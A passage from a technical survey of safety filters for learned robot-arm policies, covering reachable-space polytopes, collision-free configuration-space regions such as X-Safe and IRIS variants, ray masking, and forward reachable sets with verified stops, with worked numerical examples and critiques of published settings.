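where q̈ is the list of joint accelerations, τ the list of motor torques, τ_d the torques needed to counter gravity and the effects of the arm's own motion, and M a matrix describing how the arm's mass resists acceleration. All of these normally change as the arm moves. The method holds them constant for a short time t, which makes the predicted joint speeds and angles linear in the torques:

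speeds after t = q̇ + t M⁻¹(τ − τ_d)

angles after t = q + t q̇ + ½t² M⁻¹(τ − τ_d)

The Jacobian J then gives the predicted position of the hand,

x = x* + ½t² J M⁻¹ τ,

where x* is where the hand would end up with no motor torque at all. The arm's present speed shifts the whole set of possible positions through x*, and the torques determine its size and shape.

Each joint has a minimum and maximum motor torque, speed and angle. Since the predictions are linear in τ, these limits become six linear inequalities on the torques per joint, or 42 for a seven-joint arm. Together, the 42 inequalities define a seven-dimensional polytope of permitted torques. The formula for x projects this polytope into three-dimensional space to give the reachable-space polytope.

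Suppose the elbow is at 100 degrees and turning at 60 degrees per second, and the motor can speed it up or slow it down by up to 300 degrees per second each second. After a tenth of a second, the elbow will be between 104.5 and 107.5 degrees, whatever permitted torque the motor applies.

The example also shows a weakness in how the method treats joint limits. Starting at 154 degrees, the elbow could be anywhere from 158.5 to 161.5 degrees after a tenth of a second, and the limit cuts this range off at 160. But an elbow that coasts to 160 degrees is still moving at 60 degrees per second when it arrives, so it can't stop before passing the limit. Because the inequalities limit the joint's speed and angle separately, the polytope can include positions from which a violation is unavoidable.

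Adding the viability condition fixes this. The curve v = √(2a(q_max − q)) bulges outward, so a few straight lines drawn just inside it give a slightly cautious approximation. Each line gives a linear inequality on the predicted speed and angle, and therefore on the torques.

Obstacles can be handled similarly, as long as flat surfaces can describe the permitted space. Skuric and colleagues give the example of a hand that must remain at least half a meter high and on one side of a vertical plane. They substitute the formula for x into these conditions to get further inequalities on the torques. This works well for a table or a wall, but the space around the robot's base is not convex. To exclude the base, someone has to choose a plane with the base on one side and the hand on the other, which also rules out harmless positions on the base's side.

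The same calculation works for any point on the arm. For a link treated as a straight line, Skuric and colleagues compute a polytope for each end and take the convex hull of the two polytopes, the smallest convex shape that contains both. To account for a link's thickness, they enclose the link in a box, compute a polytope for each of the eight corners and take the hull of all eight polytopes. Doing this for each link gives an approximate envelope for the whole arm.

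### Computing the polytope

The obvious way to find the reachable-space polytope, projecting every corner of the torque polytope into space, is slow. Torque limits alone give a seven-joint arm 128 corners, and the other inequalities can create many more. Most of these corners land inside the projected shape, so they don't help define its boundary.

Skuric and colleagues avoid this with an iterative convex-hull method. It first finds a few extreme hand positions, each by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and builds the convex hull of these points. For each face of the hull, it then looks for the permitted torques that move the hand farthest outward in the direction of that face. If the hand can get beyond the face, the new position becomes another corner of the hull. The process ends when no face can move outward by more than a set tolerance,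 which was 1 millimeter in their tests. The method produces both the corners, which are useful for drawing the shape, and the inequalities Ax ≤ b, which are useful for control.

On a laptop processor, the calculation averaged about 50 milliseconds for a seven-joint Franka arm, regardless of the time horizon. Adding 10 obstacle inequalities barely changed the time, but adding 100 raised it to around 70 milliseconds, and adding 1,000 raised it to around 150 milliseconds.

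These times are for one point on the hand. Four box-shaped links have 32 corners, so at the same speed a whole-arm envelope would take about 1.6 seconds unless the polytopes were computed in parallel. Even in 50 milliseconds, an arm running at 50 commands per second receives two or three commands, and an elbow turning at 60 degrees per second moves 3 degrees. A controller could compute the polytope for a predicted future state, or use much less computation by skipping the corners and checking the torque inequalities directly.

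### How accurate is it?

To measure the polytope's accuracy, Skuric and colleagues used 100 random configurations of a simulated Franka arm and eight time horizons from 0.05 to 2 seconds. They found the torques that produce each corner of the polytope and applied them in a simulation with the full, nonlinear equations of motion. Then they compared the hand's simulated positions with the polytope.

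Up to 250 milliseconds, the polytope had nearly the same volume as the region the hand covered, and most of the simulated positions lay inside it. From half a second onward, the hand covered less than 20% of the polytope. At 2 seconds, the polytope was 12 times larger than the region the hand covered, but still didn't contain all of its positions. A simple box based on the manufacturer's fixed limits for hand speed and acceleration did worse, with more than 50 times the volume at 2 seconds.

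The method's time horizon is therefore too short for approving a whole action chunk at once. A chunk lasting one or two seconds would need at least four to eight successive checks, each starting from the arm's latest measured state.

A similar volume also does not mean that the two shapes coincide. Skuric and colleagues state that their polytope is neither an over-approximation, which would contain every position the hand can reach, nor an under-approximation, which would contain only such positions. A safeguard needs an over-approximation of where the hand could go to guarantee that it will not touch a person, and an under-approximation of the available braking to guarantee that the arm can brake hard enough. Because the polytope may err in either direction, it is a useful estimate but can't prove either claim. The accuracy test also held the torques constant in each run, so it did not cover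 a policy that changes them partway through.

*Efficient Set-Based Approaches for the Reliable Computation of Robot Capabilities* (Pickard, Padois and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute guaranteed under-approximations of what an arm can do. The method finds velocities, forces or accelerations that are available in every configuration within a given range, for example when each joint angle is known only to within 0.1 radians and each link length to within a millimeter. This guarantee suits a fallback controller, which must be able to stop the arm even if the state estimate is slightly wrong. Methods that verify a stopping plan for the whole arm are based on guaranteed over-approximations.

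### Making a learned trajectory physically possible

A diffusion policy can output a sequence of future states that the robot cannot follow, because no permitted action leads from one state to the next. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu et al., 2025) uses polytopes to correct such sequences.

The software simulates one step from the robot's current state for each extreme combination of motor commands. The convex hull of the resulting states is a polytope that approximates the set of states the robot could reach in that step. If the policy's predicted next state is outside the polytope, the software replaces it with the nearest point inside. It then builds a new polytope from the corrected state for the next step.

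This polytope is an under-approximation when the robot moves smoothly and the time step is short. Sudden contact, such as a foot landing, can invalidate the under-approximation because the true reachable set may then have gaps that the polytope includes. A robot with seven motors has 128 extreme combinations of commands, so correcting a chunk of 60 actions would take 7,680 simulated steps. The software must correct the actions in order because each polytope depends on the previous correction.

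Choosing the nearest possible state at every step can also lead the robot far from the plan. In a test with a simulated one-legged hopper, the corrected trajectory was physically possible but diverged from the policy's prediction, even though another possible trajectory was much closer to it. Bouvier and colleagues reduced this divergence by also pulling each corrected state toward a reference trajectory, or by searching only near the action the policy had predicted.

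With the polytope correction and a reference trajectory, the survival rate in simulation rose from 50% to 72% for the hopper and from 58% to 83% for a two-legged walker. It did not improve for a quadcopter, which survived 60% of the time with the correction and 65% without it. Correcting the policy's early, still noisy versions of a trajectory reduced the hopper's survival rate to 27%, compared with about 65% when the corrections came later. Including the corrections in training made no clear difference, which suggests that they may be added to an existing policy without retraining it.

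Bouvier and colleagues also tested *DDAT* on a real four-legged robot, which had to walk 3 meters along a corridor without feedback. *DDAT* succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 10 of 30 for an ordinary diffusion policy. This version didn't use the polytope. It simulated the policy's predicted action and adjusted that action with a small neural network, which automatically gives a physically possible trajectory. The result supports making plans physically possible, but it doesn't show how well polytopes work on hardware.

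None of the robots in these experiments was an arm. Impossible transitions are probably less of a problem for an ordinary arm, which has a motor for every joint and doesn't have to balance on feet. The closest result for arms comes from *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints*, which also corrects a diffusion model's trajectories during generation. It tightens the constraints to allow for errors in the model of the robot, and it satisfied new constraints better than existing methods in simulations of an arm. Bouvier and colleagues note that this work considered only linear dynamics.

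*PACT* instead trains an existing diffusion policy further so that its outputs satisfy physical constraints without correction at run time. This could reduce how often a safety filter has to intervene, but a filter is still needed because the policy can make errors even after such training.

### A folded arm is often within reach

The main limitation of all these polytopes is that they describe what the arm can do, which often includes folding. Suppose the elbow of the arm with 0.4 and 0.3 meter links is at 150 degrees and closing at 30 degrees per second, with a joint limit at 160. Within a quarter of a second, the motor could bring the elbow to that limit and put the hand less than 16 centimeters from the shoulder. The reachable-space polytope correctly includes this position. Neither constraining a policy to the polytope nor using *DDAT* would keep the arm from folding, since every step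 toward the folded posture is physically possible.

Lowering the joint limit to 140 degrees would stop this arm from folding flat, but it would also reduce the arm's reach near the shoulder somewhat. Limits on single joints still do not rule out self-collision, and a polytope for the hand does not show where the elbow of a seven-joint arm is.

Comparing the polytopes of different links is not a reliable test for self-collision. Two polytopes may overlap even if the links can never be in the shared region at the same time, and neighboring links always overlap at their joint. A lack of overlap suggests that the links won't collide but doesn't prove it, because the approximation can miss positions the links could reach.

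Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, tested a Franka arm with and without a separate constraint on self-collision. In simulation, they gave the arm a target inside its own body, much as a faulty policy might. Two of the arm's links intersected without the constraint but stayed apart with it. On the real robot without the constraint, a different target near the body triggered the built-in self-collision protection, which halted the arm. With the constraint added, the arm reached the target.

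Their constraint extends the idea of stopping distance to the whole arm. They count a state as safe if braking every joint as hard as possible brings the arm to rest without any links colliding. To avoid simulating this during operation, they trained a neural network on 3 million simulated states labeled safe or unsafe. Near the boundary of the safe states, the controller allows only accelerations that do not lower the network's safety score. It applies Del Prete's joint bounds at the same time. The full controller ran at about 155 cycles per second in simulation.

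The paper reports that the network classified 99.27% of test states correctly and recognized 99.74% of the safe states. This accuracy is good but falls short of a guarantee. The paper does not give the share of unsafe states that the network mistook for safe ones, which is more important for a safeguard. Fitting a different gripper also meant retraining the network, because the arm's shape had changed.

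Engineers can also constrain the posture without a neural network. In the method of Skuric and colleagues, the predicted joint angles are linear in the torques, so engineers can add any polytope in configuration space to the existing inequalities. If that polytope contains only configurations free of self-collision, the combined set includes only hand positions that the arm can reach in an acceptable posture.

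## Collision-free polytopes in configuration space

Given a polytope that contains only collision-free configurations, the software can easily check the commanded joint angles q by testing whether Aq ≤ b, where A is a matrix and b is a vector. Finding such a polytope is hard because self-collision has no simple formula in joint angles.

Take the arm with links of 0.4 and 0.3 meters, and suppose its base includes a block 20 centimeters wide, directly below the shoulder, with its top 30 centimeters down. If q₁ is the angle of the upper arm from the horizontal, the hand is inside the block when

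|0.4 cos q₁ + 0.3 cos(q₁ + q₂)| ≤ 0.1 and 0.4 sin q₁ + 0.3 sin(q₁ + q₂) ≤ −0.3.

These two conditions cover a single point on a two-joint arm. Every other point on the forearm has its own pair, and on a seven-joint arm the formulas multiply the sines and cosines of up to seven angles. Werner, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space*, define the obstacle that two bodies A and B create in configuration space as

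{q | A(q) ∩ B(q) ≠ ∅},

the set of all configurations in which they overlap. The definition is short, but for a general arm nobody has a practical way to turn it into an explicit boundary.

The free space isn't convex either. The example arm clears the block when it is straight and points 60 degrees below the horizontal, on either the right or the left. Halfway between these two configurations, it points straight down and runs through the block. A convex region contains the line segment between any two of its points, so no collision-free polytope can contain both configurations. Engineers therefore need either many polytopes that together cover the free space or one small polytope around the arm's current configuration.

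Checking a single configuration, by contrast, takes little computation. Werner, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning*, modeled a Franka arm as 33 spheres, which gives 527 pairs to test for self-collision. Obstacles brought the total to 1,187 pairs, and one graphics card still checked 8.6 million configurations per second. The newest methods for finding polytopes rely on this speed.

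### Growing a region from a seed

*Computing Large Convex Regions of Obstacle-Free Space through Semidefinite Programming* (Deits and Tedrake) introduced IRIS, the oldest method in this family, to find safe footholds for a walking robot. The user picks a seed, a starting point in free space, and IRIS places a tiny ellipsoid there. For each obstacle that still needs separating from the ellipsoid, IRIS finds the obstacle's closest point and puts a flat face through it, tangent to an enlarged copy of the ellipsoid. Together the faces enclose a polytope. IRIS then fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside that polytope and uses it to place a better set of faces. The ellipsoid never shrinks between rounds, and the process ends when it has almost stopped growing.

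IRIS can handle a million obstacles in seconds, but it assumes that every obstacle is convex, which the obstacles in an arm's configuration space generally aren't. IRIS also doesn't guarantee that the final polytope contains the seed, and in about 5% of the original tests it did not. For a safeguard, the seed would be the arm's current configuration, so a polytope that excluded it would be useless.

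*Growing Convex Collision-Free Regions in Configuration Space using Nonlinear Programming* (Petersen and Tedrake, 2023) extends IRIS to joint angles with an algorithm called IRIS-NP. It starts with a polytope that contains every configuration within the joint limits. For each pair of bodies that might collide, including pairs of the robot's own links, IRIS-NP uses a numerical solver to search the polytope for a configuration where they do. If the solver finds one, IRIS-NP adds a face that cuts it off, set back by a small margin so that a finite number of faces can exclude a curved obstacle. IRIS-NP moves on to the next pair after the solver fails to find a collision a set number of times in a row.

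Such solvers only search locally, so a failed search doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. The search is also slow. Growing one region took 129 seconds for a seven-joint arm among pillars and between 1 and 20 minutes for two arms at a set of shelves.

Dai, Amice and colleagues (2023) present a stricter alternative in *Certified Polyhedral Decompositions of Collision-Free Configuration Space*. They rewrite the joint angles so that the kinematics become a ratio of polynomials, which lets them prove that a whole polytope is free of collisions. The computation is too slow to run while the arm is moving. But self-collision depends only on the robot's own shape, so engineers could in principle compute certified polytopes for it in advance and recompute them when they fit a new gripper.

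### Sampling instead of solving

Werner, Cohn and colleagues replaced most of the solver's work with random sampling. Their method, IRIS-ZO, draws thousands of configurations from the current polytope, checks them for collision, and uses the colliding ones to place the polytope's faces. It runs a statistical test on the same samples to determine when to stop. On a UR3, a six-joint arm, it took 0.30 seconds to generate a region that was meant to be 99% collision-free, against 5.2 seconds for IRIS-NP. With a pair of seven-joint arms, however, it took 43 seconds and produced far smaller regions than IRIS-NP.

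EI-ZO, the 2025 method of Werner, Cheng and colleagues, moved this procedure to a graphics card and grew the polytope around a line segment instead of a point. Each face is perpendicular to the shortest line from the segment to a colliding configuration, so it can't cut through the segment. If the segment is collision-free, the finished polytope contains all of it. A planner can therefore find a rough collision-free path first, surround it with a chain of overlapping polytopes, and look for a better path inside the chain. For a real KUKA arm, computing the polytopes for one plan took about 0.12 seconds.

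### X-Safe, step by step

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of polytope as a safety filter for learned policies. For each action the policy proposes, it builds a small polytope around the arm's current configuration rather than covering a whole path. It starts with a box of all configurations within one step, where each joint may change by at most a fixed amount (0.015 radians, or 0.86 degrees, in the Franka tests). The software then runs the following loop.

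1. Draw random configurations from the current polytope. Add a few more along each joint's axis, around the current configuration and the policy's target.
2. Check them all for collision in a simulator that holds a model of the robot and its surroundings.
3. Apply the statistical test. If few enough samples collide, accept the polytope and leave the loop.
4. Otherwise, move each colliding sample toward the current configuration by bisection. This means testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the boundary between free and colliding, and repeating. Ten halvings locate the boundary to about a thousandth of the original distance.
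5. Starting with the closest of the resulting points, place a face that cuts it off. Skip any point that an earlier face has already removed, and go back to step 1.

Taking the closest points first reduces the number of faces, because a face near the arm often also cuts off several collisions farther away.

If the polytope passes the test, X-Safe uses ray masking to shrink the policy's action to fit inside it. The published settings allow at most 12 rounds, since more would take too long. If no polytope has passed by then, a fallback controller moves the arm to the Chebyshev center of the latest candidate, which is the center of the largest ball that fits inside it. For example, if the elbow can close by only 0.4 degrees before meeting a face of the polytope but can open by 2, the center of that range is 0.8 degrees in the opening direction. The fallback therefore tends to move the arm away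 from whatever it was about to hit, but the guarantee does not cover this move because the polytope has not passed the test.

### Ray masking with numbers

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, devised the ray mask for reinforcement learning. X-Safe adapts it by measuring from the arm's current configuration. Draw a ray from there in the direction of the policy's action a, and note where it leaves the box and where it leaves the polytope. Then

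safe action = a × (distance to the polytope's edge) / (distance to the box's edge).

If the box's edge comes first, the action stays as it is.

Suppose the shoulder and elbow may each change by up to 2 degrees per step, and that turning either joint forward brings the forearm closer to the base. One face of the polytope limits the sum of the two changes to 1.8 degrees. The policy outputs a change of 0.5 degrees for the shoulder and 1 degree for the elbow. The ray from the origin through this action leaves the box of per-step limits at (1, 2), a distance of 2.24, and leaves the polytope at (0.6, 1.2), a distance of 1.34. The second distance is 0.6 times the first, so the arm turns its shoulder by 0.3 degrees and its elbow by 0.6.

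The policy's original action was already inside the polytope, since 0.5 + 1 is less than 1.8. Projection, which moves an action to the nearest safe one, would not have changed it. The ray mask shrinks it because it scales every action along the ray by the same factor, so that the largest one fits. If the action had been (1, 2), the mask would have given (0.6, 1.2), which is on the face. Projection would have given (0.4, 1.4), which is on the same face but in a different direction. The ray mask keeps the proportions between the joints, so for a movement this small the hand travels in roughly the original direction.

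It also makes the arm slow down as it approaches an obstacle. If the face doesn't move and the policy keeps outputting (0.5, 1), each step covers half of the remaining distance. The distance shrinks from 1.8 degrees to 0.9, then 0.45, and is less than 0.06 after five steps. The arm gets closer to the face without crossing it, which is safe but does not get the arm around the obstacle.

The size of the starting box matters for the same reason. If the box extended farther than the arm can move in one step, X-Safe would find obstacles earlier and start shrinking actions that could not have reached them. Beaudin and colleagues found that a box extending exactly one step worked best for both safety and performance.

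### What the guarantee covers

Two numbers define the guarantee. The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of the polytope's volume in collision, and δ, the acceptable chance of being wrong. The method then promises that

Pr[colliding volume / total volume > ε] ≤ δ.

With confidence of at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the polytope's volume is in collision. X-Safe's published settings are δ = 0.005 and ε = 0.02, which give at least 99.5% confidence that no more than 2% of the volume is in collision.

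This doesn't certify the particular action the arm carries out. A colliding share of 2% would mean a 2% chance of collision if the filter picked a configuration from the polytope uniformly at random, but a policy doesn't choose at random. If it keeps steering the arm toward an obstacle, the ray mask keeps placing the arm near the faces on that side, where most of the remaining collisions probably are.

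A region with 2% of the polytope's volume can also be wide. In seven dimensions, a copy of the polytope shrunk to 57% of its width in every direction has only 2% of its volume. The bound alone is therefore a poor guide to how far the arm is from the nearest collision.

In EI-ZO's planning tests, Werner, Cheng and colleagues allowed only 0.5% of each polytope to collide. But for a simulated Franka arm, the first path through the polytopes still collided in 40.22% of problems when they planned for the shortest path, and in 21.36% when they planned for the fastest. Optimized paths tend to cut corners, which takes them to the edges of the polytopes. The planner checked each path finely, removed any collisions it found from the polytopes and planned again. Every final path was free of detected collisions. A safety filter could also run one more collision check on the masked action before sending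 it to the arm, which would take little time compared with the thousands of checks used to build the polytope.

The guarantee applies to each polytope separately, and X-Safe builds a new one at every step. An average guarded episode in the Franka test lasted about 1,040 steps, so at δ = 0.005 the guarantee allows an average of up to five polytopes per episode to exceed the 2% limit.

It also depends on the collision checker never labeling a colliding configuration as free and on the obstacles staying still. The polytope describes only joint angles, not speed, so X-Safe needs either small steps or a separate limit based on stopping distance.

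### Did X-Safe use enough samples?

The statistical test accepts a polytope if the share of colliding samples is at most (1 − τ)ε, where τ is a safety factor, set to 0.5. With ε = 0.02, no more than 1% of the samples may collide. The theorem that Werner, Cohn and colleagues proved for this test requires at least

M = 2 log(1/δ) / (ετ²)

samples. With X-Safe's settings, this comes to 2,120. The paper's list of parameters gives M as 1,024.

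The logarithm must be natural, because the proof uses a Chernoff bound, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting a polytope to e^(−Mετ²/2). The correct number of samples is therefore 2,120. A base-10 logarithm would give only 921, which would remove the discrepancy but contradict the proof. The full procedure needs more samples because it repeats the test and must divide δ among the rounds. The first round takes 2,319 samples and the twelfth takes 4,307. *X-Safe* also mentions ε = 0.01 in one place, which would double all these numbers.

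X-Safe's test may have used more than M samples. The parameter list describes M as the "number of particles," which in IRIS-ZO and EI-ZO is a separate setting for how many colliding samples the software moves by bisection. Both methods draw either that many samples or the number the test requires, whichever is larger. If X-Safe's code does the same, its test had enough samples.

If the test used 1,024 samples, the theorem's Chernoff bound on the chance of a wrong acceptance rises from 0.5% to 7.7% per test. That bound is loose, and a direct calculation gives a tighter one. The test accepts if at most 10 of the 1,024 samples collide. When exactly 2% of the volume is in collision, about 20 samples should collide on average, and the chance of 10 or fewer is about 0.8%. Over 12 rounds, the chance of a wrong acceptance is at most about 9%. The confidence would then be at least 91% instead of 99.5%,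 which is a significant drop, but the method would still be useful.

How the software draws the samples may matter more. The theorem assumes that they are spread evenly over the polytope, but each sample comes from a random walk inside it, and the walk must be long enough that its endpoint barely depends on where it started. Werner, Cheng and colleagues used 60 steps per walk for their seven-joint arm, while X-Safe's settings list 6. If six are too few, the samples cluster around the starting points and the test may miss collisions elsewhere.

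### Results on the Franka arm

The main test of X-Safe is a simulated task in which a Franka arm picks a can out of a cluttered bin and drops it into another bin. Beaudin and colleagues ran a diffusion policy on its own, with X-Safe, and with RAIL, an earlier filter that corrects actions using reachability analysis and a simplified model of the arm.

| Controller | Success | Time steps in collision | Intervention rate | Average episode |
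|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 76% | 24.7% | n/a | 900 steps |
| With X-Safe | 70% | 0.02% | 55% | 1,041 steps |
| With RAIL | 58% | 2.4% | 24% | 1,259 steps |

The drop in collisions is far too large to be chance. Over 50 episodes, 0.02% is about 10 of 52,000 time steps, whereas the policy alone spent about 11,000 in collision. Most of the policy's collisions occurred when a cereal box in the bin had fallen over at the start, which put the observation out of distribution and led the policy to make extreme, random movements. X-Safe worked in this situation, where a filter is most needed.

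Beaudin and colleagues note that 0.02% is much lower than the 2% in the guarantee. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because the 0.02% is a share of time steps and the 2% is a share of volume. A policy that spent most of its time far from obstacles would also have a low time-step figure.

The success rates are less clear. In 50 episodes, the policy succeeded 38 times alone, 35 times with X-Safe and 29 times with RAIL. The six-episode gap between the two filters could easily be due to chance. The collision figure for RAIL is also in doubt, since its developers reported no collisions on the same task. Beaudin and colleagues used the published code and could not tell whether the collisions came from a bug or from a failure of the method itself.

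X-Safe intervened more than twice as often as RAIL, yet the policy succeeded at least as often with X-Safe. Ray masking probably explains part of this, because it often changes actions that were already safe. Each change counts as an intervention, even though it may be slight. The intervention rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter disturbs a policy.

When Beaudin and colleagues replaced the fallback move to the Chebyshev center with a plain stop, the arm got into deadlocks. While the arm is stopped, the policy receives nearly the same observations and may keep proposing the same blocked action, whereas backing away at least changes those observations.

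### A real arm, a human operator and two arms

On a physical xArm7, Beaudin and colleagues placed a virtual obstacle across the path a diffusion policy had learned for a pick-and-place task. The obstacle existed only in X-Safe's simulator, so the policy's camera images stayed similar to those it was trained on. Without an obstacle, the unguarded policy succeeded in all five runs, taking 38 seconds on average. With the obstacle and X-Safe, it succeeded in four of five runs without a collision, but took 169 seconds. X-Safe changed 84.5% of the actions.

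In the fifth run, the arm got stuck at the obstacle. The fallback may have contributed, because in this experiment it also took over whenever an action would have ended very close to the polytope's edge. The policy can then keep pushing the arm toward the obstacle and the fallback can keep pulling it back. This is called a livelock, because the arm keeps moving but makes no progress. A filter that prevents collisions needs a way to detect this and hand control to a planner or a person.

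The team used a virtual obstacle because a physical one had disrupted the policy by itself. The policy failed in all five unguarded runs with a real obstacle of the same size. In three, the arm hit the obstacle and then hovered over the bin without opening its gripper, and in the other two it never picked up the object. X-Safe might have prevented the three collisions, but it could not have made the policy open the gripper.

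A person also deliberately steered the same arm toward obstacles. The operator's device sent hand poses, which an inverse-kinematics solver converted to joint angles before X-Safe masked them. X-Safe kept the arm from hitting the obstacles, including one that appeared only after the operator had grasped the object.

The worst result came from a simulated two-armed Aloha robot that had to exchange two pots. The VLA model π0 succeeded in 7 of 16 episodes without X-Safe and in none with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Collisions fell from 1.2% of time steps to zero. X-Safe changed only 20% of the actions, fewer than in any other test, but the robot typically grasped a pot and then got stuck. Beaudin and colleagues think the corrections pushed π0 out of distribution and its errors compounded, but they also say the low intervention rate suggests that X-Safe was not the only cause.

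X-Safe also adds computation time, averaging 0.2 seconds per action on the xArm and taking 0.54 at worst. It was slowest near obstacles, where it needed more rounds. Like *DDAT*, it has to correct the actions in a chunk one after another. At 0.2 seconds each, a chunk of 60 actions would take 12 seconds to correct, even if it contained only two seconds of motion.

### Folding without contact

A collision-free polytope excludes folded configurations only if they involve contact, so it may still contain configurations in which the elbow is almost fully bent or the arm is close to a singularity. X-Safe's experiments did not measure folding, and the published collision rates do not separate self-collisions from collisions with objects.

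The underlying methods can also exclude such postures. IRIS-NP accepts any inequality constraint on the configuration. Petersen and Tedrake used one to keep a gripper within 0.15 radians of level so that a mug would not spill, and they list the distance between two points on the robot as another possible constraint. In the example arm, keeping the hand at least 20.5 centimeters from the shoulder would stop the elbow from bending past 150 degrees. A seven-joint arm would also need a constraint on the swing of its elbow.

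X-Safe could do this even more simply, because it needs only a function that checks whether a configuration is acceptable, not a formula for the obstacle. Adding a minimum distance between hand and shoulder to that function would take one extra comparison per sample, since the collision check already computes where every link is.

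## Forward reachable sets with a verified stop

X-Safe's polytopes describe joint angles but not speeds, so they can't establish whether a moving arm can stop. Another family of methods checks the stop before the arm begins a movement. Software computes a forward reachable set, here the whole volume the arm could pass through while moving and then braking. If that volume touches an obstacle, the arm does not begin the movement.

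Suppose the elbow is at 140 degrees, turning at 60 degrees per second, with a limit at 160 and brakes that slow it by 300 degrees per second each second. The policy commands the elbow to continue at this speed for 0.2 seconds. That would take it to 152 degrees, and braking would take it to 158, so the filter accepts the command. The policy then commands another 0.2 seconds at the same speed, which would take the elbow to 164 even before braking. The filter rejects this command, and the arm carries out the stop that the filter has already verified.

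### The argument by induction

Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to a whole arm in *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*. Each plan consists of half a second of motion followed by half a second of braking. During the motion, the software searches for the next plan, which must start where the motion ends and also finish with a stop. If it finds a safe plan in time, the arm switches to it. Otherwise the arm carries out the braking from the old plan.

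The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest and clear of obstacles, so staying still is safe. Whenever it has a verified plan that ends in a stop, it either gets another such plan or carries out the stop and stays still. It therefore always has a safe option, however bad the proposed movements are.

Holmes and colleagues tested their planner on six joints of a simulated Fetch arm in 100 scenes with randomly placed boxes. The planner reached the goal in 84 scenes and stopped safely in the other 16. CHOMP, a standard planner that penalizes collisions, reached the goal in 82 and produced a colliding path in the other 18. In seven harder scenes, the team first guided their planner with waypoints on a straight line to the goal, regardless of obstacles. It completed none of the tasks but had no collisions. With waypoints from a better path planner, it completed five. A filter for a learned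 policy should likewise prevent collisions even when the policy's guidance is too poor to complete the task.

### What the proof assumes

The arm must be able to brake as hard as the planned stop requires. Holmes and colleagues require the braking phase to be long enough for the arm to stop from its top speed, but their published settings don't satisfy this. At the listed maximum deceleration of 60 degrees per second squared, a joint moving at the listed limit of 180 degrees per second needs three seconds to stop. The plan allows half a second, which is enough only at 30 degrees per second or less. The planner's constraints wouldn't rule out a stop that exceeds the deceleration limit, because they limit acceleration before braking but not during it. The published settings may contain a mistake, or the joints may have moved slowly in the tests. Anyone reusing the method should check these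 settings first.

The arm must also follow its plan closely. Holmes and colleagues cite controllers that keep each joint within about 0.01 radians of the plan if nothing disturbs the arm. At the shoulder of a fully stretched 0.7-meter arm, that error moves the hand by 7 millimeters. *Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) replaces the assumption of close tracking with a controller called ARMOUR, whose tracking error has a proven bound even when the masses of the robot and its load are uncertain. ARMOUR also calculates the motor inputs that every plan in a family would require.

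The software needs the obstacles' positions, and most of these methods assume that the obstacles stay still. Thumm and Althoff, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, compute reachable sets for people as well as for the robot. Their filter guarantees that the arm stops completely before a person is within its range.

Finally, standing still must be safe, which is not true if another arm is about to swing into the same space. In *NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2026), each arm treats the others as possible adversaries. If an arm can't find a plan in time, it uses a neural network to choose the most evasive action instead of stopping. That may be a better reaction to a moving arm, but its safety depends on the network's accuracy and on perfect knowledge of the other arms' states.

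### From an interval of angles to a swept region

Nobody has a practical formula for the exact volume that a moving arm sweeps through, so these methods compute a larger volume that is certain to contain it. The construction starts with one joint. Suppose a straight arm 0.7 meters long turns only at the shoulder, from 15 degrees below the horizontal to 15 degrees above it. The tip's horizontal distance from the shoulder stays between 0.676 meters (0.7 cos 15°) and 0.7 meters, and its height stays within 0.181 meters (0.7 sin 15°) of the shoulder's. The arc that the tip follows therefore fits inside a rectangle 2.4 centimeters wide and 36.2 centimeters tall.

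This rectangle is a simple zonotope, a polytope consisting of all points

z = c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ,

where c is the center, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each β can take any value from −1 to 1. Here c is (0.688, 0), and the generators are (0.012, 0) and (0, 0.181). Zonotopes are convenient because adding two of them only requires adding their centers and pooling their generators.

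The software applies the same range of rotations to every point in the link's volume, so the result covers the whole link and not just its tip. For an arm with several joints, it multiplies the sets of possible rotations along the chain and adds the possible positions of each joint. Each step gives a set that contains the true one, so if the final set misses every obstacle, the arm will too.

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) uses this rectangle to check the output of imitation policies. The formula in its lemma is slightly wrong because it centers the rectangle on the straight line between the arc's endpoints. In the example, that rectangle would end at 0.688 meters and miss the middle of the arc. The paper's proof describes the correct rectangle, so the error is probably a misprint.

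### Why the filter refuses harmless motions

The corners of the rectangle are about 72.3 centimeters from the shoulder, but the arm is only 70 centimeters long. If a thin post stood at one of these corners, the filter would reject a motion that could not hit it. Dividing the motion into three 10-degree parts, each with its own rectangle, reduces the excess from 2.3 centimeters to less than 3 millimeters, but the software then has three times as many sets to check.

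Treating the joints as independent causes a larger error. Suppose the shoulder turns from 0 to 30 degrees while the elbow turns from 90 to 60. The two angles always add up to 90 degrees, so the forearm points straight up throughout. If the software uses only the two ranges, the sum could be anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees, so it reserves space for a forearm swinging through 60 degrees. Dividing the motion into ten equal parts reduces this to 6 degrees per part.

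Polynomial zonotopes can avoid the error by keeping track of what the joints have in common. Michaux, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Planning for Articulated Robots Using Reachability-based Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, define them as the set of all points

z = c + Σ gᵢ x^αᵢ + Σ hⱼ yⱼ,

where each x^αᵢ is a product of powers of shared variables, the y's are independent, and all the variables lie between −1 and 1. If the shoulder angle is 15 + 15x and the elbow angle is 75 − 15x, the x cancels in the sum. Shared variables also let the software compute one set for a whole family of plans and then substitute the values for a particular plan, which shrinks the set to the volume that this plan needs.

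The model of the arm's shape also restricts where the arm can go. Holmes and colleagues enclosed the Fetch's links in cylinders with a radius of 14.6 centimeters, so their planner would not move the arm through a gap narrower than about 29 centimeters.

### From reinforcement learning to RAIL

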